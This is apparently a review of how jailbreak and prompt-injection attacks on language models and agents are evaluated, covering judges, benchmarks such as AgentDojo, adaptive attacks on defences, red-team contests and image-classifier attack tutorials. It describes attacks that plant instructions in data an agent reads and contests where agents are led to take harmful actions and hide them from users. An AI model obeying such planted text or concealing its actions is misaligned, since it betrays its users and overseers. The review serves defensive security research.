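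Souly and colleagues designed this score after trying to reproduce a published jailbreak that translated requests into a rarely used language. The jailbreak's inventors had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4, but the full responses turned out to be mostly empty or incoherent. When Souly and colleagues scored 37 jailbreaks on three models, most scored far lower than in the papers that introduced them. The models were still not safe, since choosing the best of the 37 for each request gave average scores between 0.95 and 0.99.

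Two experiments tested the suspicion that many jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer harmful requests. The first applied the jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would answer harmful requests anyway, so any drop in the score had to come from worse answers. The second applied them to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge test and gave these to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower performance the most. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore overrates these attacks.

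### Checking the judge

All three 2024 benchmarks compared judges with human labels. Mazeika and colleagues labelled 600 responses, and Chao and colleagues labelled 300. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from 1 to 5, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the median. For the first two comparisons, the table shows how often a judge agreed with people. For the third, it shows how far the judge's average score was above theirs.

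| Judge | HarmBench test | JailbreakBench test | StrongREJECT test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 56.0% | +0.48 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 66.9% | 72.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4 with earlier instructions | 88.4% | 90.3% | not comparable |
| HarmBench judge | 93.2% | 78.3% | +0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | not tested | 90.7% | not tested |
| StrongREJECT scoring guide | not tested | not tested | +0.01 |

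(The three tests used slightly different lists of refusal phrases.)

Looking for refusal phrases was an inadequate way to judge whether an attack had succeeded. In a separate check, Mazeika and colleagues found that this method classified about 72% of randomly chosen harmless texts as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. In the StrongREJECT test, its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 tended to run against the human raters' ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The correlation was 0.82 for the HarmBench judge and 0.85 to 0.90 for the two StrongREJECT judges.

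Good language-model judges did much better, but their scores depended on the responses used to test them. The HarmBench judge's agreement fell from 93.2% on its designers' data to 78.3% on JailbreakBench's, largely because it misjudged many of JailbreakBench's 100 harmless examples. On StrongREJECT's data, it did almost as well as StrongREJECT's judges. Mazeika and colleagues had also adjusted the HarmBench judge's instructions on the same responses they used to measure its agreement, so the 93.2% figure is probably somewhat too high.

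No automated judge can agree with every human label, because people disagree with each other. The three experts who labelled responses for JailbreakBench agreed about 95% of the time. Llama 3 70B came close to that as a judge, with 90.7% agreement. Chao and colleagues chose it over GPT-4, which did about as well, because anyone can keep a copy of Llama 3 70B, while OpenAI can change or withdraw GPT-4.

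An agreement rate of 90% can still produce misleading results. If α is the true success rate, the judge reports

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes it recognises and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. For Llama 3 70B, these were 94.5% and 11.6%. With the same error rates, it would report 78% for an attack that really succeeds 80% of the time, which is close enough. But for an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, it would report 16%.

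Error rates vary with the kind of response. Llama 3 70B gave several attacks in the JailbreakBench tests a success rate of 0%, so it evidently doesn't count one in nine plain refusals as successful attacks. This variation is a problem for rankings because the same judge may be accurate for an attack that produces mostly refusals and badly wrong for one that produces mostly rambling text.

### Eight attacks and three judges

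Nguyen and colleagues measured how much these choices affect a comparison of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests without near-duplicates. Each success rate for one attack on all three models is thus based on 150 cases. They compared three judges:

- Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
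- A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between responses, counts it if its risk score is above 0.5.
- Qwen3 30B follows the StrongREJECT scoring guide and counts it if the score is above 0.5.

| Type of attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by another language model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
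| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Gradient-guided search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier but last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 final Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker either, so the low figure for this attack is much more believable than the high one.

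The other disagreements are harder to settle. The Qwen3 judge was not always stricter than the classifier or keyword matching. For the fictional scenario, it found 56 successes in 150, while the classifier found none. On Vicuna, it counted all 50 persuasion cases as successes, four more than keyword matching did, possibly because a response can include a refusal phrase and still comply. Nobody can say which judge was right without human labels for the individual responses.

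The attacks were also allowed different numbers of responses per request. The fictional scenario got one, translation got four, and rewriting could use up to 25 in five separate searches. In a follow-up on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues allowed the fictional scenario and rewriting at most five responses each and scored the responses with the Qwen3 judge.

| Attack | Original test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
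| Fictional scenario | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from leading the fictional scenario by 32 points to trailing it by 50. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each revision depends on the ones before it. The fictional scenario's gain is easier to interpret. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, five independent responses would have succeeded at least once for about 85% of requests. The actual rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

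Nguyen and colleagues also tested Llama 2 without an attack, sending each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and 0.8 is the default in Ollama, the program they used to run the model. With one response per request, the success rate had been 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge.

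Some of the responses behind these figures were incoherent text that contained words from the request. If the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 responses to each request, a false-positive rate of 0.7% could have produced its 50% figure with no real successes. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%, which suggests that many of the successes were genuine, but the researcher had no fixed criteria. The experiment still raises a concern about HarmBench and JailbreakBench, where models always output the most likely next word and so give one fixed response to each input. A refusal in such a test doesn't show that the model would refuse every time in ordinary use.

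Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and StrongREJECT's own validation, which used a different language model, doesn't cover it. The same Qwen3 model also helped to write the persuasion attacks and guided the refinement attack, which may have favoured both. The researchers ran the experiment only once, didn't fully record which responses each judge received, and don't claim statistical significance. By the formula Souly and colleagues use for their own benchmark, a rate based on 50 requests can be off by about 12 points in either direction at 90% confidence. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far larger than that, but many of the smaller differences are uncertain.

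They recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which would give language models a counterpart to the robustness curve. They also recommend trying the unaltered request as many times as the attack, since some of the attack's apparent success may come from asking repeatedly.

### Seven models and the effect of size

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested whether larger models resist jailbreaks better. They sent 250 prompts, 50 from each of five attack families, to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main judge, Phi-4, classified responses as harmful, partly harmful, refused or confused, and they counted the first two as successes. A simpler rule-based judge counted any response of at least 50 characters with no refusal phrase as a success.

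| Model | Parameters | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

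Llama 3.1 ranked as the most vulnerable model under the rule-based judge but sixth when Phi-4 was the judge. Much of the difference came from punctuation. The rule-based judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so the judge counted at least 49 of its refusals as successful attacks. Those refusals alone added almost 20 points to its score.

The main judge, Phi-4, is also questionable because it read only the first 500 characters of each response and was one of the seven models under test. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful responses after they had seen the results. With those included, disguising requests with codes or unusual spelling was the most successful family of attacks, at 62.3%, but Phi-4 rated only 7.1% of the responses fully harmful. If only fully harmful responses count, Phi-4 moves from fifth to second most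 vulnerable. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated either judge, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 had.

They found a correlation of −0.64 between the number of parameters and the success rate, with a p-value of 0.12, and concluded that size does not significantly predict robustness. That correlation is fairly strong, but with only seven models it would have had to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. The result is therefore compatible both with larger models being safer and with size having no effect. The seven models also come from five developers with different training methods, so they differ in more than size.

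Mazeika and colleagues had made a better comparison in 2024, between models of different sizes from the same developer. In six such families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no link between size and robustness, but large differences between families. This suggests that training matters more than size, at least for models of that period. The exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, for which attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. These attacks counted as successful only if the model produced the actual text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller models were unable to do so.

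## 2024 to 2026: adaptive attackers and tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and uses tools, such as programs that send email or transfer money, whereas a chat model only writes text. Access to tools exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert the model from its user's task by planting instructions in material it reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill might also include an instruction to send money to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the file's contents as text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

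It is often easier to tell whether a prompt injection succeeded than whether a jailbreak did, because testers can check for a specific result, such as a transfer in a bank record. But prompt injections, like jailbreaks, have no perturbation budget, so testers again have to decide how much effort to put into an attack.

### AgentDojo's two scores

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments in which agents carry out everyday tasks.

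| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each test case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same environment. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could have written it, such as in an email the agent must read to do its task.

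Two short functions score each run. The utility function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, based on the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. The security function checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the judge too.

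AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met. If, in 100 cases, an agent does only the user's task 50 times, only the attacker's 5 times, both 20 times and neither 25 times, its utility under attack is 50% and its targeted attack success rate is 25%.

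An agent that never uses a tool would be safe but useless, like a chat model that refuses everything, so neither score means much alone. An agent can also seem secure because it is incompetent. Among the ten models Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. AgentDojo therefore also gives agents the malicious tasks as ordinary requests, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If an agent can't do a task when its user asks, failing at it under attack is not evidence of robustness.

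In 2024, every model tested on AgentDojo completed less than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened the text. But these attacks were generic messages, not tailored to the model or its defence. Debenedetti and colleagues expected stronger ones, so they designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks, defences and tasks.

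A later benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether agents refuse harmful requests from the user. Another, AgentDyn, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, according to *StepGuard* (2026). A defence that makes an agent ignore every instruction it finds in a document could do well on AgentDojo but fail on AgentDyn.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated for language models what the retests of 2018 and 2020 had done for image classifiers. They selected twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, aiming for a variety of techniques:

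- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the model's prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden check. MELON runs the agent again with a different, harmless request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since these probably came from the injected text.

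Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attribute these low rates to the tests, which typically reused old attack texts or ran a general-purpose search without adapting it to the defence. Their own attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search guided by a language model, and human contestants. They checked the successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes exploited the scoring instead of beating the defence.

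The attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in all cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and they got past Data Sentinel every time. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases and allowed the evolutionary search up to 800 queries for each. The table compares this search with a fixed attack from AgentDojo. The second column gives the share of user tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

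| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
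| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored a 0% attack success rate, even if it did nothing. The fixed attack also overstated the robustness of MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but it cut the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%.

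Much of the difference came from the attacker's persistence rather than from knowledge of the defence. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with full knowledge.

The table also shows why tests need a utility score. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half.

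Nasr and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the prompting defences added no robustness. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger search would have done better against this model, but they did not run one. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Their attack would have failed against such defences in most of the chosen cases, because injected text can't change a plan that already exists. These defences suit fewer tasks and make agents less useful, but without them the study doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

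### What human testers added

Nasr and colleagues held a contest on AgentDojo tasks with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people entered. The contestants and the search both attempted injections against 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded in each combination, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the humans, because it sets one run of the search against up to several hundred people. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Human testers clearly found attacks that the program missed, but part of their advantage came from having so many people.

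Counting a defence as beaten once anyone gets through also hides how much effort each defence took to beat. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. However, these shares are unreliable because each defence was tested on only one pair of tasks and contestants submitted as often as they liked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when Spotlighting was added, which more likely reflects who submitted what than harm done by the defence.

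### Government institutes and public contests

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made its own version of AgentDojo, documented in NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes the work as part of a joint exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. Weights & Biases, a software company, reports that repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would be enough to succeed at least once 82% of the time, so some of the attacks must have failed consistently.

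The two institutes also supported public contests on a platform run by the company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first contest, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
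| Held | March to April 2025 | late 2025 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the 2025 challenge, contestants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in its data. AI judges scored the entries, and contestants could appeal to human experts from the institutes. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

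In the later contest, the agent had to perform a harmful action and hide it in its final answer to the user. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model usually judged the answer. Contestants saw the models under random pseudonyms. This was a useful precaution because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and those companies' models were in the contest.

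Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A company whose agent reads thousands of outside documents a day may care more about the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded than about the success rate per attempt.

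Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. But the rates are averages across beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

The two contests don't show whether agents became safer, because they used different models and scenarios and only the second required concealment. Zou and colleagues' average success rate of 12.7% across both kinds of attack is measured per user session. Per attempt, the rate was about 3.4%, close to the 3.2% in the later contest.

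### Attacks that transfer downwards

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost immune.

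The full collection succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, although it included attacks that had already worked on that model. It may also make models released later look more robust than they are. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but nobody had selected attacks for their success against it.

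### Are these problems harder than image classification?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are less clearly defined because nothing limits the attacker's text and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Some successful attacks are also trivial, as when a model repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied.

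The problems are harder to solve for text than for images because text consists of separate words rather than continuous pixel values, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks. People often write the best attacks, so a developer can't simply generate them in bulk and train against them. Robustness can't be proved either, because a proof needs a bounded set of changes to the input, and attacks on text have no such bound.

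Evaluation is difficult because judges are unreliable, and their disagreements can reverse a ranking. It is also hard to measure whether a general-purpose model is still useful. Many leading models are closed, and their developers may update them without notice, so a test may be impossible to repeat later.

Biggio drew a similar contrast in his 2025 keynote. He said the field had spent its first twenty years on toy problems and made little progress, even though the problems had a clear mathematical form. He argued that attacks on language models are more realistic, but that security is ill-defined and so harder to evaluate.

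The record of image classifiers supports only part of this. The retests of 2017 to 2020 showed that clear definitions had not produced good tests, but the definitions made the mistakes easy to prove and progress visible. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points between 2017 and 2024, so "little progress" is too harsh for that benchmark, even if its attackers are unrealistic.

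Prompt injection still has some of these advantages. Rando and colleagues accept that the attacker's goals are often clear and that AgentDojo can measure success precisely, but point out that simulated environments are limited and difficult to extend. The main obstacle is finding the best attack rather than recognising a successful one.

They also consider several objections. One is that the field has simply moved from artificial problems to real ones. Another is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, because some outputs are never acceptable. They reply that a harmful request can be split into harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack, which they say may be true on average but not in the worst case. The results for Opus 4.5 fit that answer well, since attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 35% of scenarios.

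Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state their purpose. They argue that showing a deployed system is unsafe can be valuable without a formal definition of harm, but that research meant to advance the science should use narrower, measurable problems.

### Fixed tasks with changing attacks

Fixed attacks take little compute, and every laboratory can run the same ones. For 80 AgentDojo cases, a fixed attack needs 80 runs, while the search by Nasr and colleagues could use up to 64,000 queries. Results from adaptive attacks are also harder to reproduce. Separate runs of that search varied widely, and the results of a contest depend on who enters and which models they choose to attack.

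But a fixed attack can become ineffective within a year or so, as the zeros for GPT-5 Mini show. Given the size of the errors, an easy-to-run fixed test is reasonable for rejecting weak defences, but a claim of robustness needs an adaptive test.

Testers can keep part of a benchmark fixed and change the rest. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo's tasks and scoring programs with new attacks, so their results can be compared with those of the fixed attack on the same cases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* turns 4,700 attacks from the 2025 challenge into a benchmark with a private leaderboard, which the organisers plan to update through further contests. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when given one attack per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios when given ten.

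In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues released the scenarios and judging code of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena so that anyone can try new attacks on any model, but they kept most of the successful attacks private. They plan quarterly contests with new scenarios and the latest models. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models for training and holds back others for later tests. The two institutes receive the full set of attacks and can run the benchmark independently.

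This reduces the risk that developers fit their models to published attacks, but new scenarios make it hard to compare rounds. A model that does better in August than its predecessor did in April may have faced easier scenarios. Repeating some scenarios and retesting a few old models in each round would help show whether the models had improved or the scenarios had become easier.

Developers' reports use both kinds of test. Nasr and colleagues list xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 among the evaluations that reuse fixed sets of malicious prompts. Dziemian and colleagues, citing Anthropic, say that frontier models are evaluated with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from experience. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, has sections on Shade and on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and lists six rounds of the arena up to August 2026.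 Reflection also helped pay for a three-week public contest to attack agents in the form that companies deploy, and entered Beam in it.

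## Tutorials, courses and example code: how the methods were taught

Since at least 2017, tutorials have given beginners working code for attacking a classifier. Judging what a failed attack means is harder, and tutorials differ widely in how much they teach about it.

### First lessons, 2017 and 2018

Some of the earliest teaching was in research papers. Carlini recalls that he and Wagner had only recently moved from computer security to machine learning when they wrote their attack paper, so they remembered what newcomers needed explained. About the first third of the paper describes earlier work. Carlini and Wagner also stated details that other papers had left unclear, such as whether an attack used logits or probabilities and whether pixel values ran from 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Most of these choices have since become standard.

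Carlini (2017) also prepared a session in which participants used a ready-made program to attack Inception, an ImageNet classifier. They altered a picture of a panda, ran the classifier on it, and then tried their own pictures and other target labels. Athalye wrote a step-by-step guide to a targeted attack using PGD. One success in exercises like these is enough to show that an ordinary network is easy to fool, so students don't have to interpret failed attacks.

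Biggio and Roli taught a half-day tutorial called *Wild Patterns*, which introduced security researchers to attacks on training data as well as on finished models. Its examples came from spam, malware and biometric identification as well as images. In their survey of the same name, they set out three rules for designers: know your adversary, be proactive and protect yourself. Being proactive means simulating attacks before a system goes into use. Spam filter designers instead reacted to real attacks. When spammers began to put their text inside images in 2005, the designers responded with text recognition, and the spammers then added random noise to the images to make the text harder to recognise.

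The survey also explains that black-box attackers in practice know what a model is for, and therefore roughly what kind of data trained it and which inputs might affect it. This corrects the common idea that they know nothing about the model. AAAI's *Adversarial machine learning tutorial* (2018) likewise combined work from security and machine learning and covered attacks on both training and test data.

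### Attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry and Kolter centred their 2018 NeurIPS tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, on optimisation. Mądry gave the introduction and the closing part, and Kolter taught attacks, verification and training in between. Their web notes, which come with code, explain first how to find the worst change to an image and then how to train a network to withstand it.

*Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, 2020) restates the notes in slides and repeats some of their experiments. The first example is a photograph of a pig, which an ImageNet classifier labels "hog" with 99.6% probability. After 30 gradient steps with a budget of only 2/255, the classifier labels the altered photograph "wombat" with high confidence. When the attack also lowers the loss for a chosen label, "airliner", the classifier gives the photograph that label instead.

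The attacker's task is the inner maximisation of the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues had set out in 2017. The notes begin with a linear classifier, for which the answer is exact. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier is right when y(w·x + b) is positive. This quantity is the margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker lowers it most by moving every pixel value by the full ε against its weight, which gives

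$$\delta^*=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),\qquad \text{worst margin}=y\,(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

If the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, their absolute values add up to 3.5, so the worst attack within a budget of 0.2 lowers the margin by 0.7. An image with a margin of 1 is still classified correctly, but one with a margin of 0.5 is misclassified. The designer can put this worst-case margin into the training loss without generating any adversarial images.

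Zhang trained such a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It misclassified 2 unaltered test images, and 1,872 when the attacker had a budget of 0.2. After training on the worst margin, it misclassified 45 images under attack and 9 unaltered ones. The slides give the error rate under attack before robust training as 18.7%, and Zhang could not reproduce the sharper drop in the original notes, probably because Zhang's code divides by all 10,000 MNIST test images. Only about 2,100 of those are zeros or ones, so the true error rate was close to 89%.

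### Three ways to handle a deep network

A deep network has no such formula, so the notes give three substitutes, each of which bounds the loss. A lower bound on the loss gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and vice versa, because a higher loss means a less robust network.

| Method | Worst-case loss | Robust accuracy | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a perturbation, as in FGSM and PGD | lower bound | upper bound | adversarial training |
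| Exact solution by integer programming | exact | exact | too slow |
| Convex relaxation, which solves an easier problem containing the original one | upper bound | lower bound | certified training |

The chapter on search also shows students an attack that fails because of a flaw in the attack itself. The first version of PGD in Zhang's slides steps along the raw gradient, which is tiny for a trained network. Even with a step size of 10,000 and 1,000 steps, it did little better than the single-step FGSM and seemed to leave one image of a zero unchanged. The fix is to use only the sign of the gradient, as standard PGD does.

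For certificates, the notes use interval bounds, which are simpler and looser than the straight-line bounds of Weng and colleagues. The program finds the lowest and highest value each unit could have and, like their method, carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit has weights of 2 and −1, its first input lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and its second lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then its lowest value is 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 and its highest is 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9.

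The ranges from interval arithmetic are too wide because it ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method puts it between −1 and 1. The excess width grows with every layer.

### From attack to training

The fourth chapter of the notes, *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, covers the outer minimisation, the designer's half of the problem. PGD solves the attacker's half only approximately, and Kolter and Mądry report that adversarial training works better the closer the attack comes to an exact solution. They also recommend starting PGD from random points. Otherwise, training may produce a loss that is nearly flat at the training images but steep just beside them, which would weaken the attack.

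They trained three small networks on MNIST, one on ordinary images, one on PGD images and one on the interval bounds. The table gives their accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. PGD ran for 20 steps against the first network and 40 against the others.

| Training | No attack | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.94% | 29.17% | not computed |
| PGD | 99.15% | 97.14% | 0% |
| Interval bounds | 94.85% | 92.21% | 90.33% |

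For the third network, the true robust accuracy is between 90.33% and 92.21%. For the second network, the two methods only narrow it to between 0% and 97.14%, because the interval bounds certify nothing unless the budget is below about 0.001. Training on the bounds makes them useful, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The budget also has to start tiny and increase gradually, because a network trained with the full budget from the start learns to give every digit the same probability and never recovers.

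Kolter and Mądry tell readers to be very careful with an accuracy like 97.14%, because a network easily learns to resist the particular attack it was trained on. They therefore try FGSM, more steps, a different step size and a random start, and accuracy stays between 97.1% and 97.5%. But all of these attacks follow the gradient of the same loss, so they could all fail if the network masked its gradients. They also describe the new step size as smaller, but their code uses 0.05, five times the default of 0.01. They do say that testers should also try other optimisers and repeated random starts.

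As further evidence of real robustness, Kolter and Mądry's notes include a plot of the loss around one image. The loss is much flatter for the PGD-trained network than for the ordinary one. The plot covers only two of 784 directions, and Kolter and Mądry acknowledge that the loss could rise steeply in another.

The notebook code also doesn't clip altered pixels to the valid range. It keeps each change within 0.1, but a black pixel can still end up at −0.1. This gives the attacker slightly more room than the usual threat model does, so it can't make a network look more robust than it is. But anyone who copies the code will get figures that are hard to compare with those from code that clips the image.

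Treating robustness as a single optimisation problem helps students see why so many defences failed. A defence that disables PGD makes the inner problem harder to solve without lowering its true maximum. But someone must still decide which changes to allow, and in his slides Mądry calls this an important question "that we put aside". The notes say that the set of images people would regard as the same is extremely hard to define. They also caution against generalising from MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best networks known at the time had 45% accuracy under attack and less than 30% guaranteed accuracy.

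Mądry's closing part covers the drawbacks of robustness. It presents a theorem about a data set for which a single example is enough to train a classifier with over 99% accuracy, while a robust classifier needs many more examples just to do better than guessing. The last slides list adaptive evaluation as a major need.

### What the official PyTorch example teaches

Many programmers may learn about adversarial attacks from the documentation of software they already use. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) is the official example for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It explains white-box and black-box attacks, gives the code for FGSM and runs it on a small MNIST network. The network's accuracy falls from 99.1% without an attack to 87.4% at ε = 0.1, 48.6% at 0.2 and 14.1% at 0.3.

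The code is sound for this purpose, since FGSM is strong enough to show that an undefended network is vulnerable. The code also clips the altered images correctly. But Inkawhich calls the attack "remarkably powerful" and doesn't warn that it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The page, last updated in January 2025, ends by suggesting that readers try to defend a model against their own attacks. A reader who did so with FGSM could easily end up with a defence that stops FGSM but few other attacks.

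Comparing the PyTorch tutorial with Kolter and Mądry's notes suggests how much a single-step attack can miss. At ε = 0.1, the tutorial's network keeps 87.4% accuracy under FGSM, while the normally trained network in the notes keeps 29.2% under 20 steps of PGD. Both are small convolutional networks with about 99% clean accuracy, though differences in design, training and clipping probably explain part of the gap.

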